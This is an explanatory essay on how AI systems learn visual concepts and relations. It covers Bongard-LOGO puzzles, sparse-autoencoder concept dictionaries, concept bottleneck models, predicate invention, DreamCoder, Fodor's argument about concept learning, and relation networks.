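Bongard-LOGO is a set of 12,000 computer-generated puzzles that researchers can use to study finding a rule separately from seeing the parts. Each puzzle has two sets of six drawings, as in the original Bongard problems, plus a thirteenth drawing to classify. Every drawing comes with the program that produced it, a list of lines and arcs with their lengths and angles. An equilateral triangle, for example, is three equal lines with a 120-degree turn after each.

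In *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Vaishnav and Tammet (2026) gave these programs to twelve language models, which never saw the drawings. They tested the models on three types of puzzle. In free-form puzzles, the rule is a particular sequence of strokes. Basic puzzles use known shapes and combinations of them, and human-designed puzzles test whether a solver can handle new shapes or new combinations. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

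| | Free-form | Basic | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, images | 50.2% | 49.8% | 50.1% |
| Twelve language models, programs | 78.1% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| The same twelve, programs and the rule | 79.3% | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Four models that accept images, visual baseline | 62.6% | 57.1% | 57.5% |
| The same four, programs and one image | 62.4% | 55.3% | 58.2% |

Phi-4-Reasoning did best on free-form puzzles, getting 96.2% of them right from the programs. Vaishnav and Tammet conclude that the main obstacle is how models represent images, rather than how they reason.

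But the first two rows come from different models, so the gap between them may partly reflect Gemini's weaknesses. The last two rows come from the same four models, which did about as well in the visual baseline as when they were given the programs plus an image of the drawing to be classified. If better representations added 20 or 30 percentage points, the programs should have made a clear difference here too.

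Three of these four models are also among the twelve, which allows a rough estimate of how much the programs helped. The fourth, LLaVA-Llama3, scored about 50% even with programs and an image. If it also guessed in the visual baseline, the other three must have averaged about 67%, 60% and 60% there on the three types of puzzle. With programs alone, they averaged 75%, 66% and 64%, which suggests a gain of about four to eight points. The gain in the comparison with Gemini was 11 to 28 points. The three models' free-form average fell from 75% to 67% when the image was added to the programs, though the instructions also changed.

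It's also unclear how often the models found a rule. Vaishnav and Tammet randomly reassigned the twelve examples to the two sets, so that the intended rule no longer separated them. Nine models still classified about 70% of the free-form drawings and 60% of the basic ones correctly. Vaishnav and Tammet argue that the shuffled sets can still contain patterns that happen to fit the thirteenth drawing. Or a model may answer "positive" whenever the new program resembles several others, whichever set they are in. The models did lean towards "positive". With the examples in their proper sets, they classified 98.5% of the positive free-form drawings correctly but only 61.4% of the negative ones.

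Telling the models the rule raised their average score by about one point at most. Either they had usually found it already, or they had trouble applying it to a list of lines and angles. The second explanation seems more likely for human-designed puzzles, where they got only 61% right even with the rule. Some rules, such as "uneven band four arcs", were also hard to understand.

The free-form results are still impressive for general-purpose models that nobody trained on this drawing language. But the programs contained no errors, because the puzzle generator wrote each program first and then made the drawing from it. A system that starts with a photograph has to find the lines, arcs or blocks itself, and the facts it reasons about will leave out any part it misses.

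## Learning the features from images

In 2007, the computer scientists Sanja Fidler and Aleš Leonardis presented a method that learns the parts of objects from photographs, layer by layer. It starts with short edges at a few orientations, which the designers supplied. It looks for groups of edges that often appear in the same arrangement and stores the most common ones as parts, such as corners and curves. Each later layer combines the previous layer's parts in the same way, until the parts are large enough to outline a whole object.

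Zhangzhang Si and Song-Chun Zhu (2013) added alternatives with AND-OR templates, which use AND for parts that appear together and OR for parts that can replace each other. An arch would be two uprights AND a top block, which is a brick OR a wedge. Their program learned both the parts and the alternatives from example pictures with no parts marked. The learned templates look much like ones a person might have written.

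Neither method could compete with neural networks. Fidler and Leonardis's program fixed each layer before learning the next, so it could not use errors in its final answers to correct badly chosen parts in earlier layers. Backpropagation uses such errors to adjust all of a network's layers together. In 2012, the neural network AlexNet had the right category among its top five guesses for about 85% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. After that, researchers who wanted readable features mostly trained a network first and then looked for those features inside it.

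### Factoring a network's activity

For each picture, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers called activations. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks learn more features than they have activations, so they store each feature as a pattern across many activations.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these patterns. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use a standard version. Its encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{a}$ into a list of scores $\mathbf{h}$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from those scores as well as it can:

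$$\mathbf{h} = \text{ReLU}\left(W_E^\top(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}_D)+\mathbf{b}_E\right), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_D^\top\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of $W_D$ is one entry in the dictionary, a pattern of activations, and the scores determine how much of each entry the decoder adds. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise the average, over all training pictures, of

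$$\|\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j h_j$$

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises every score above zero, so a trained autoencoder gives each picture only a few nonzero scores.

In a made-up example, a network has two activations and a dictionary with three entries, (1, 0) for a hooked beak, (0, 1) for webbed feet and (−0.6, −0.8) for a striped wing. The encoder uses the same numbers as its weights, and all the constants are zero. For the activations (−3, −4), the wing's score is (−3)(−0.6) + (−4)(−0.8) = 5. The results for the beak and feet are −3 and −4, which the encoder sets to zero because they are negative.

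| In the picture | Activations | Beak | Feet | Wing | Rebuilt activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked beak, webbed feet | (2, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0 | (2, 3) |
| Striped wing | (−3, −4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (−3, −4) |
| Striped wing, hooked beak | (−1, −4) | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | (−2.28, −3.04) |

With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5 for each of the first two pictures, all from the penalty on scores. For the last picture it is 2.56 + 0.38 = 2.94, because the autoencoder misses the beak. Two activations can represent three features only if the features rarely occur in certain combinations. The assumption that few features are present at once is the bias that exempts this method from the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, but that assumption can be wrong.

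Training has to find the dictionary entries, and it doesn't name them. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The network produces 768 activations at each of 49 positions in a picture, and the dictionary had 8,192 entries. Activations rebuilt from these entries captured 99.8% of the variation in the originals. Sharma then looked at the image patches with the highest scores for individual entries. One entry responded to the struts between a biplane's wings, another to the windows of business jets, and a third to the windows of airliners.

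### Classifying with the dictionary

If the entries capture what a network has learned, a simple classifier should work from their scores alone. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues tested this with a system called UCBM in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024). They built the dictionary with an older technique, non-negative matrix factorisation, which also writes activations as sums of entries but allows no negative numbers in the entries or the amounts.

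UCBM measures how similar an image's activations are to each entry and subtracts a threshold learned separately for that entry. It drops any entry whose resulting score is below zero. A weighted sum of the remaining scores then determines the category.

| | Original network | UCBM | Entries available | Entries used per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% | 3,000 | 21 |
| Birds | 76.7% | 74.6% | 200 | 81 |
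| Scenes | 53.7% | 50.9% | 1,825 | 51 |

The thresholds make decisions much easier to read. Without them, UCBM was slightly more accurate on ImageNet (79.6%), but almost all of the 3,000 entries affected every decision. Even with the thresholds, 81 reasons for classifying a bird as a crow are more than most people would read.

Schrodi and colleagues build the dictionary first and the classifier afterwards. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents BotCL, which learns both together. Each of its features marks a region of the image and gets a score, which training pushes towards 0 or 1. Training also rewards the system when images of the same category have similar sets of features, when each feature looks similar wherever it occurs, and when different features look different.

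With 50 features, BotCL classified 74.0% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary network of the same type. On the first 200 categories of ImageNet, BotCL got 79.5% right and the ordinary network 78.6%. With more than 200 categories, BotCL was less accurate than the ordinary network. Users also have to find a suitable number of features for each set of pictures by trial and error.

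On handwritten digits, BotCL learned a feature for the lower end of the vertical stroke in a 9, although nobody had specified that strokes matter. When Wang and colleagues switched this feature off in a version that can redraw a digit from its features, the redrawn 9 looked something like a 0.

The researchers also asked people to pick a phrase that described the regions each feature marked, or to answer that nothing fitted. For the bird images, people found a suitable phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Two people chose the same phrase for a BotCL feature 53% of the time, not far below the 60% for hand-marked regions.

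Features that are useful for classification may not be the ones a person would list. In a test with artificial pictures whose categories were determined by five shapes, BotCL's features often covered several shapes at once, while those found by simple clustering nearly always covered just one. Yet BotCL reached an accuracy of 99.8%, compared with 74.7% for the clusters. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of features may be highly arbitrary, since different sets can classify about equally well.

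### Naming the entries

A person can name a few dozen features by looking at examples, but a dictionary may have thousands. De Santis and colleagues, at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, use GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from 2025, to name them. They first remove entries that are hardly ever active. For each remaining entry, they show the model the ten pictures with the highest scores, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten pictures in which the entry is inactive. Half of the inactive pictures are as similar as possible to the active ones, so the model has to find the detail that separates them. The model is not allowed to answer with the name of a category.

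They treat the resulting name as a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 check up to about 1,000 pictures for each concept and record whether the named thing appears. They then train a new layer to predict these labels from the network's activations, and a classifier that makes its decision from the layer's scores. The final model is a concept bottleneck model whose list of concepts came from a network.

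To measure how many concepts a decision depends on, they multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the signs and count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the count is three, because 6 + 3 + 0.6 = 9.6 out of 10.

| | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
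| About 5 concepts per decision | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Average of six settings, from 5 to 30 concepts | 74.2% | 75.5% | 73.6% |
| Concepts available | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |

The model uses an average of five concepts for each prediction, although MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) gives five as the limit. Up to 5% of each decision can come from other concepts. De Santis acknowledges in the same article that ordinary networks are still more accurate.

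The explanations can help find mistakes. In one case, the model wrongly classified a skin lesion as basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it had detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero gave the correct diagnosis. Other explanations are harder to accept, such as those that use skin tone as a concept for ordinary moles. These concepts probably arose because the highlighting slightly changed the look of the skin around the mole and GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

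De Santis and colleagues also ran their method with random words instead of the concepts' names. On the birds, the real concepts gave better accuracy when decisions used three to five concepts. With ten or more, the random words did about as well, so much of the accuracy came from leakage. Shorter explanations are therefore more trustworthy as well as easier to read. However, even at the strictest settings, random words did far better than chance.

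Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, present another method, PCBM-ReD, which uses the fact that CLIP represents pictures and phrases in the same way, as lists of numbers that it can compare. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and have a multimodal model describe the pictures with the highest scores for each entry. A language model turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and rejects those that are not visible or that describe the background. From the rest, the method picks phrases that together rebuild CLIP's representations as accurately as possible. It can then write a picture $\mathbf{I}$ as a sum of a few phrases $\mathbf{c}_j$:

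$$\mathbf{I} \approx \sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{c}_j$$

The method discards whatever the phrases don't capture and classifies the picture from the sum. Its accuracy averaged 87.0% over 11 sets of pictures, compared with 87.4% for a simple classifier that used CLIP's full output. It was slightly more accurate than that classifier on birds (84.8% versus 84.5%) and somewhat less accurate on skin lesions (81.4% versus 83.2%).

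This small loss does not show that the phrases are the right ones, because a large enough set of phrases can rebuild almost any representation, whatever the phrases mean. Using only a few phrases for each picture limits this problem, and a test with random phrases would show by how much.

### What the strongest examples hide

Both naming methods rely on the pictures in which an entry is most active. De Santis and colleagues take the 500 active pictures for labelling from the top 1,000. If an entry is active in 20,000 pictures, the label GPT-4.1 produces does not have to account for the other 19,000, which may show something else.

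Sharma's aircraft entries show that a single entry can mix several parts. One responds mainly to the fairings under the wings that cover the flap mechanism, and also to various parts of the fuselage. Another responds mainly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the engine, and its strongest examples all show the Boeing 737. "Landing gear" would be a natural name for it, but "part of a 737" might be closer to what the network uses. These mixtures appeared among the 50 strongest patches for each entry, so weaker activations could well be more varied.

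The MIT method retrains on labels, which makes a concept's score match its name more closely. De Santis and colleagues compared pictures that GPT-4.1 had labelled as having a concept with pictures it had labelled as lacking it. Their model gave the picture with the concept a higher score about 90% of the time for birds and 81% for skin lesions. For the hardest tenth of the skin concepts, the figure was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the explanation describes the new classifier, and what the original network does with an entry's weaker activations remains unknown.

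As with prototypes, strong examples of a feature don't show which of their shared properties matters. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) connects the learned features to an image generator, so a person can turn one feature up or down and watch the picture change. If only a bird's head becomes yellower, "yellow head" is a reasonable name for the feature. The person still has to notice and describe the change, and the generator may also alter something else in the picture.

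### Another run, another dictionary

Training an autoencoder again with a different random seed can produce a different dictionary. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same language model and data with different random seeds, and found that only about 30% of the features recurred. Thomas Fel and colleagues found similar instability in image networks that year. They proposed the archetypal sparse autoencoder, which requires every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of activations from real pictures. This keeps entries from drifting far from the activations of real pictures and makes the dictionaries from different runs much more alike.

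The accuracy figures for UCBM and the MIT method give little evidence about whether learning the concepts again would produce the same explanations. Both teams trained their classifier three times and got almost the same accuracy each time, but Schrodi and colleagues kept UCBM's dictionary fixed, and De Santis and colleagues kept the MIT method's concept labels fixed. A new dictionary might have supported the same accuracy with different explanations. That would be a serious problem for someone who wants to know why a network made a decision, since the two explanations couldn't both be complete.

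Someone also has to choose the size of the dictionary. A larger one may split "window" into windows of business jets and windows of airliners, and neither version is wrong. De Santis and colleagues limited theirs to four times as many entries as activations to keep the labelling affordable. Naming and labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost roughly $420, or about 16 cents per concept.

A more basic question is whether training an autoencoder makes its entries more meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random, untrained ones on four layers of a small CLIP model. For rarely active entries, the comparison included pictures with middling and low scores as well as those with the highest. Some trained entries in two of the layers clearly showed a single concept. Many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from random entries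 was not always sharp.

This result shows that a row of similar pictures is weak evidence. CLIP already gives similar pictures similar activations, so even a random pattern will tend to pick out pictures with something in common. But the result comes from judging a sample of entries by eye, so it doesn't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

### Features that people have no word for

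An entry that looks confusing may be a mixture of several concepts, or a single concept that people have never needed to name. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases without asking whether a feature matches a human idea. They start from the QPM classifier, which assigns at most five features to each category and weights them equally. They then check which units deeper inside the network are active when a feature is active. If these activation patterns form separate groups, the method splits the feature into one concept per group.

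One test used a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models, which should share almost no features except colour. QPM nevertheless used many of its features for both birds and cars. MonoQPM separated the birds from the cars in all of these features, although it had no information about which collection each picture came from. Within the birds, it split one feature into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows, and assigned the parakeet auklet to both.

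Splitting a feature should also make the classifier's second and third choices more sensible. If a feature responds to both gull wings and car doors, a picture of a gull raises the scores of some cars, so the classifier has to list more categories to be 88% sure of including the right one. On ImageNet, MonoQPM's lists were on average 66% as long as QPM's. Splitting is designed to leave the top choice unchanged, so accuracy stays the same. However, the limit of five features increases the average penalty for putting too little probability on the right answer. On ImageNet, this penalty was 1.36, compared with 0.96 for the unrestricted network.

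This is good evidence that the mixtures are real, but the number of concepts in them is less certain. On the birds and cars, Norrenbrock and colleagues chose a standard statistical criterion, which gave an average of 2.6 concepts per feature. Three other criteria gave between 2.0 and 3.7, and all four made the lists about equally short.

The concepts also remain unnamed, and pictures don't always make their meaning clear. In some splits, both groups of birds show the strongest activation at the eye, so a person can't tell how the network separates them. People may still be able to learn from such cases, and De Santis and colleagues point to researchers who extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

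### Parts without labels

A system can also learn its features without category labels or text. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) starts from DINOv2, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures, and uses a dictionary of 1,024 entries. For each picture, it selects at most 16 entries and assigns every location to exactly one of them, which gives a map of parts such as head, wing and tail. For each part, it also stores a code for how this example differs from the typical one, such as what kind of wheel a car has. A small network then has to rebuild DINOv2's description of the whole picture from the map and the codes alone.

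Pardyl and colleagues trained the same kind of simple classifier on the original and the rebuilt descriptions:

| | DINOv2 | DisParQ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| Birds | 90.4% | 89.4% |
| Cars | 93.2% | 91.0% |
| Dogs | 88.6% | 87.8% |
| Flowers | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Sixteen parts can thus almost replace the full description, but only together with the codes. Without the codes, performance fell by 12.2 percentage points. A code is also harder to interpret than a part, because it records that there is a difference but not what it is.

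In one study, 120 people looked at examples of a part and then tried to find it among four regions of a new picture. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with the prototype network PIP-Net and 53% with a dictionary based on CLIP. Guessing would give 25%. On a stricter measure of whether an entry marks the same part in every picture, DisParQ scored 16.3%, while six other methods that learn without category labels scored between 4.4% and 12.4%. Its entries are more consistent than earlier ones, but still far from marking the same part every time.

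A dictionary also reflects whatever its source network learned. If the network's activations encode the water behind a water bird, the autoencoder's training doesn't reward leaving it out. Pardyl and colleagues warn that even parts that look coherent may carry such shortcuts. PCBM-ReD's filter removes background concepts from the list, but the background information can remain in the network and reach the classifier through other concepts.

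DisParQ's map would show where the two uprights of an arch are, and a person could see the gap between them, but no entry in the dictionary stands for "do not touch". If the system uses that relation at all, it does so inside the small network that turns the map into a description, where nobody can read it. Pardyl and colleagues measure how much a part matters by removing it and checking how far the category's score falls. For an arch, this could show that both uprights matter, but not that they must not touch.

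## Inventing new relations

DisParQ's dictionary has no entry for "do not touch" because each entry describes a single region of a picture, and touching involves two regions. A program has to find both uprights before it can compare them, so any mistake in finding the parts carries over to the relation. There are also far more possible relations than features. A feature picks out a subset of the blocks in a picture, so three blocks allow 2³ = 8 possible features. A relation such as "supports" picks out a subset of the six ordered pairs of blocks, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations. With ten blocks, there are 1,024 possible features and 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible relations, not counting those that involve three blocks, such as "between".

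### New words for a logic learner

Logic learners usually get their relations from people, but some can add to the list. Predicate invention is a learner's creation of a feature or relation that was not in the vocabulary it was given. Suppose that a learner has "on the ground", "supports" and "touches", but no word for an upright. It could define one and then use it to define the arch:

$$
\begin{aligned}
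\text{upright}(Y,X) &\leftarrow \text{ground}(Y),\ \text{supports}(Y,X)\\
\text{arch}(X) &\leftarrow \text{upright}(Y,X),\ \text{upright}(Z,X),\ \neg\,\text{touches}(Y,Z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The two rules have five conditions between them. An arch rule that used only the original words would also need five, so the new word saves nothing yet. It becomes useful when the learner goes on to tables, because a slab on four legs takes eight conditions in the original words and only four with "upright". The invented word doesn't quite match the ordinary one, because it describes a role and not a shape. A cube counts as an upright if it stands on the ground and holds something up.

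Shorter rules are easier to find. *Learning programs by learning from failures* adds that they reduce the number of examples a learner needs.

*Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) presented an early program of this kind, CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards). Resolution is a step in logical deduction that derives a new statement from two others. CIGOL reverses this step, starting with the statements it has and finding simpler ones that would imply them. These simpler statements may require a predicate that isn't in CIGOL's vocabulary, in which case it creates one and asks a human teacher to name it.

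*Turning 30* (2020) judges the early attempts at predicate invention unsuccessful, and the popular logic learners of the 1990s left it out. Predicate invention returned with Metagol, a system that learns by filling in metarules such as the chain rule. If no known relation fits a blank, Metagol can put a new symbol there and learn a rule for that symbol too. Muggleton, Lin and Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2015) give the example of a learner that knows only who is whose father or mother, and has to invent "parent" to learn "ancestor".

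People still restrict what such a system can invent by choosing Metagol's metarules or, in ILASP, another logic learner, by specifying how many objects a new predicate relates. ALPs, which *Turning 30* also describes, invents predicates without being given the task they will be used for. It searches for rules that summarise the given facts in new terms, and for other rules that rebuild the facts from the summary, much as an autoencoder does with activations.

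### Relations from pictures

In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, Sha, Shindo and colleagues applied the idea to images of coloured spheres, cubes and cylinders on a table. Their system, NeSy-π, starts with a lot of help. A network that people trained on labelled scenes finds the objects, and a depth camera supplies their positions. The system is also given six basic predicates, which cover whether an object is in the picture, its shape and colour, the distance and direction from one object to another, and the slope of a row of objects. Distances are divided into bands, each a twentieth of the table's width.

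NeSy-π builds rules one condition at a time and gives each a score,

$$\text{score} = P \times N$$

where $P$ is the rule's average confidence on the positive scenes and $N$ is one minus its average confidence on the negative ones. It then joins several good rules with "or" to make a new predicate, which later rules can use. There are $2^n - n - 1$ ways to join two or more of $n$ rules. That is 1,013 for ten rules and over a million for twenty, so the system limits how many it joins and keeps only the best results.

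One of the tasks was to learn "close". In the positive scenes, two objects were at most a seventh of the table's width apart, and in the negative scenes they were at least half its width apart. NeSy-π invented a relation labelled "inv_pred253", which holds when the distance falls in any of five neighbouring bands. Sha and colleagues give the range as 15% to 40% of the table's width, which seems inconsistent with a maximum of a seventh, or about 14%, in the positive scenes. No scene showed a distance between a seventh and a half of the table's width, so the examples didn't determine where "close" ends.

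The comparison system, αILP, learns rules in a similar way but doesn't invent predicates:

| Pattern | Score of αILP | Score with NeSy-π |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects close together | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Three objects with the same colour and shape | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Two parallel rows | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Square | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Letters of the alphabet, average of 26 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The gain on letters was small, but the time needed to learn one fell from 126 minutes to 65. Sha and colleagues withheld the handwritten definitions of relations, such as "same colour", that αILP can normally use. The results therefore show that invented relations can make up for missing ones, but give little evidence of whether they are as good as those a person would write. For rows and letters, the system also had a ready-made step that grouped the objects into lines, so it didn't have to discover that lines matter.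 This step turns a check mark of seven objects, with 21 pairs to compare, into two lines with one pair.

A more serious weakness is that the new relations are lists of cases. A person who understands "same colour" can apply it to a colour they have never seen before, but NeSy-π's version might be "both blue or both red", which is wrong about two green objects until the system adds a case for green. The lists can also become very long. *Neural-Symbolic Predicate Invention*, an earlier workshop paper by Sha and colleagues, reports 100% accuracy on seven of the eight patterns tested, but only 90% on "full house", whose positive scenes had 3,024 variations.

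### Building a library of programs

*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that invents new commands for a programming language. The system starts with a set of tasks and a small library of basic commands, then repeats three phases. In the waking phase, it searches for a program that solves each task, starting with the programs that a neural network rates as most promising. In the abstraction phase, it looks for pieces that the solutions share and adds them to the library as new commands. In the dreaming phase, it makes up tasks by running random programs built from the library, and trains the network on these and on the tasks it has already solved.

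The abstraction phase tries to make the library and the solutions as short as possible in total. For a library $L$ and tasks $x$, it minimises

$$-\log P[L] \;+\; \sum_{x}\ \min_{\rho}\ \bigl(-\log P[x\mid\rho]\,P[\rho\mid L]\bigr)$$

The first term is the length of the library. In the second, $\rho$ ranges over different ways of writing the program found for task $x$, and $-\log P[\rho\mid L]$ is the program's length when it can use the commands in $L$. For most tasks, $P[x\mid\rho]$ is 1 if the program solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, so only working programs count.

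Drawing polygons is a simplified example. A program for a triangle might be "repeat 3: forward, turn 120", which has five symbols if we count each word and number. A square is "repeat 4: forward, turn 90". Writing the angles as 360/3 and 360/4 reveals the shared pattern "repeat *n*: forward, turn 360/*n*". Storing that pattern as a new command, "polygon", takes seven symbols, and each shape then takes two ("polygon 3"). For two shapes, the total rises from 10 symbols to 11, so the command isn't worth adding, but for three it falls from 15 to 13.

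Much of the work is searching for such rewritings. In one case, two short programs for lists of numbers had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. Ellis and colleagues found a way to represent all of them at once in a compact form that took minutes to compute.

In the drawing test, DreamCoder controlled a pen and had to reproduce 160 pictures, half of which it saw only after training. After 20 cycles, its library had commands for polygons, circles and spirals. It also had one for radial symmetry, which takes any drawing program as input and repeats the result around a centre. This command specifies how parts are arranged, whatever the parts are, so it is much closer to a general relation than "both blue or both red".

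The other visual test had 107 towers of toy blocks. DreamCoder received a picture of each tower and the position of every block, and had to write a program for a simulated hand to build a copy. Its library came to include arches, staircases and bridges. On both tests, it learned to solve nearly all of the new tasks, while no alternative solved more than 60%. The alternatives included versions of DreamCoder without the abstraction or dreaming phase.

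DreamCoder thus invented the concept of an arch, but as a command for building one. The hand places the blocks so that there is a gap between the uprights, so the program need not state that they mustn't touch. Using the command to classify a given structure would require searching for a program that reproduces the structure and checking whether that program uses the arch command. People inspected the library and then named its commands.

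### Can a learner acquire a new concept?

All these inventions combine things that people supplied. NeSy-π could not have invented "close" without a way to measure distance, and DreamCoder's polygons consist of pen movements and loops. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can never go beyond such combinations, and that the idea of learning a concept is confused.

In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition*, a symposium transcript by Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), Fodor gives two versions of the argument. Both assume that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. In the older version, a learner needs some basic concepts to state any hypothesis, so it can't learn those concepts by testing hypotheses. Fodor also thought that most everyday concepts are basic, because attempts to define them in simpler terms fail. On this view, people don't learn most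 of their concepts.

The newer version doesn't need the claim about everyday concepts. Suppose "bachelor" means "unmarried man". To learn this, a person has to consider the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men. But someone who can think about unmarried men already has the concept of a bachelor. Fodor allowed that people might acquire concepts in other ways, for instance when an experience triggers them, but he wouldn't call that learning.

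The argument fits the logic learners well. With three yes-or-no features, all 256 possible concepts are available before the learner sees its first label, and the labels only help it choose among them. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) points out that the argument also applies to neural networks. Training changes the weights, but the network's design determines in advance what any setting of the weights can compute.

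The psychologist Susan Carey shares some of Fodor's doubts about existing theories. In *Precis of the origin of concepts*, Carey (2011) complains that models of concept learning don't explain where their features come from, and argues that no combination of perceptual features can express "cause" or "seven". But she thinks children can create new basic concepts. In her account of number, they first learn "one, two, three, four" as a list of words with little meaning. They connect the first few words with small sets of objects, which they can already tell apart. They then work out that each word means one more object than the word before, and extend this to the rest of the list. The words serve as placeholders until they acquire a meaning. Carey calls this Quinean bootstrapping.

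The philosopher Georges Rey replied that children must already have been able to express these numbers, and that bootstrapping only makes the concepts available for use. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, maintains that bootstrapping creates new resources for representing the world. The outcome depends on which analogies between words and sets a child can draw initially, and Rule and Piantadosi note that Carey doesn't specify these.

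Another psychologist, Jean Mandler, suggested at the symposium that babies start with about 16 spatial primitives, including contact, surface, up and down. In her account, they form their first concepts by redescribing what they see in these terms, without testing hypotheses. If she is right, people don't have to invent "touches" from nothing either.

Rule and Piantadosi, who treat concepts as programs, accept that learning can't increase what a mind could express with unlimited time and memory. A general-purpose programming language can already express every possible computation, and they think the human mind can too. But real learners have limits, and learning can increase what they can express within those limits. For example, a mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time can't express a concept that needs six. If it learns and names two three-symbol combinations that make up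 the concept, it can then express the concept with two symbols.

DreamCoder shows how large this effect can be. With its learned library, it took under ten minutes to find a list-sorting program with five function calls. The same program written in the original commands has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years. The system could express sorting from the beginning, but being able to express a concept is a very weak sense of having it.

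*Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) makes a different objection to the argument. Many models of learning generate hypotheses at random. Such a learner can find the right hypothesis by luck, and succeeding once by luck doesn't show that the learner already had the ability.

These replies work well for combinations, but they don't explain where a first measurement of distance or contact comes from.

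A learner can start from very little, but learning then takes a lot of computation. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder only a handful of commands from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It rebuilt many standard tools for working with lists, but needed about a year of processor time to learn 20 introductory programming tasks. The researchers concluded that learning so much from so little is unlikely to be the best route to AI.

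### Relations inside neural networks

Neural networks can start from pixels and learn relations without a list of predicates. In 2017, Adam Santoro and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the relation network, which compares every pair of regions in a picture. For regions $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and a question $q$, it computes

$$\text{answer} = f\Bigl(\sum_{i,j} g(o_i,o_j,q)\Bigr)$$

where $f$ and $g$ are small networks. The same $g$ handles every pair, so whatever it learns about one pair applies to all the others. On CLEVR, a set of questions about artificial pictures of simple solids, the relation network answered 95.5% correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. Its designers had decided that it should compare things in pairs, but not what it should compare them for.

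The regions in a relation network are squares of a grid, each of which may contain half an object or two objects. Object-centric networks are designed to find the objects first. Slot Attention (Locatello et al., 2020) uses a fixed number of "slots", each a list of numbers. The network divides the parts of the picture among the slots and updates each slot's numbers from its share. It repeats this for a few rounds, and is trained to redraw the picture from the slots alone. On simple artificial scenes, this is enough to give most objects their own slot without any labels. Photographs were much harder until later versions reconstructed the features of a large pretrained network instead of the pixels.

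A network that can find the objects may still not learn a general relation between them. In 2018, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre showed that "same or different" was surprisingly hard for the networks of the time. A relation network that had learned it for some combinations of colour and shape failed on combinations it hadn't seen, much as the rule "both blue or both red" fails to identify two green objects as the same colour.

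One remedy is to hide the objects from the later layers and pass on only a measure of how similar each pair is:

$$r_{ij} = \phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ describe two objects, and $\phi$ is a learned function that turns each description into a list of numbers. The later layers receive only $r_{ij}$, so they can't learn separate rules for blue and red. Taylor Webb and colleagues call this design a relational bottleneck. Networks that use it can often apply "same" to new shapes after training on a few. Large pretrained networks can also do this without the bottleneck. In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues found that versions of CLIP with some extra training could judge "same or different" almost perfectly on kinds of picture they hadn't trained on.

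Networks can therefore learn relations that transfer better than NeSy-π's lists, but people can't read the relations they learn. The function $g$ produces a list of numbers for each pair, and training rewards only the right final answer. One of those numbers might rise when two blocks touch, when they are merely close, or when both are large. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. The IVNTR system invents predicates for planning a robot's actions and trains a neural network to detect each one, but its designers say the predicates' physical meaning is hard to interpret.

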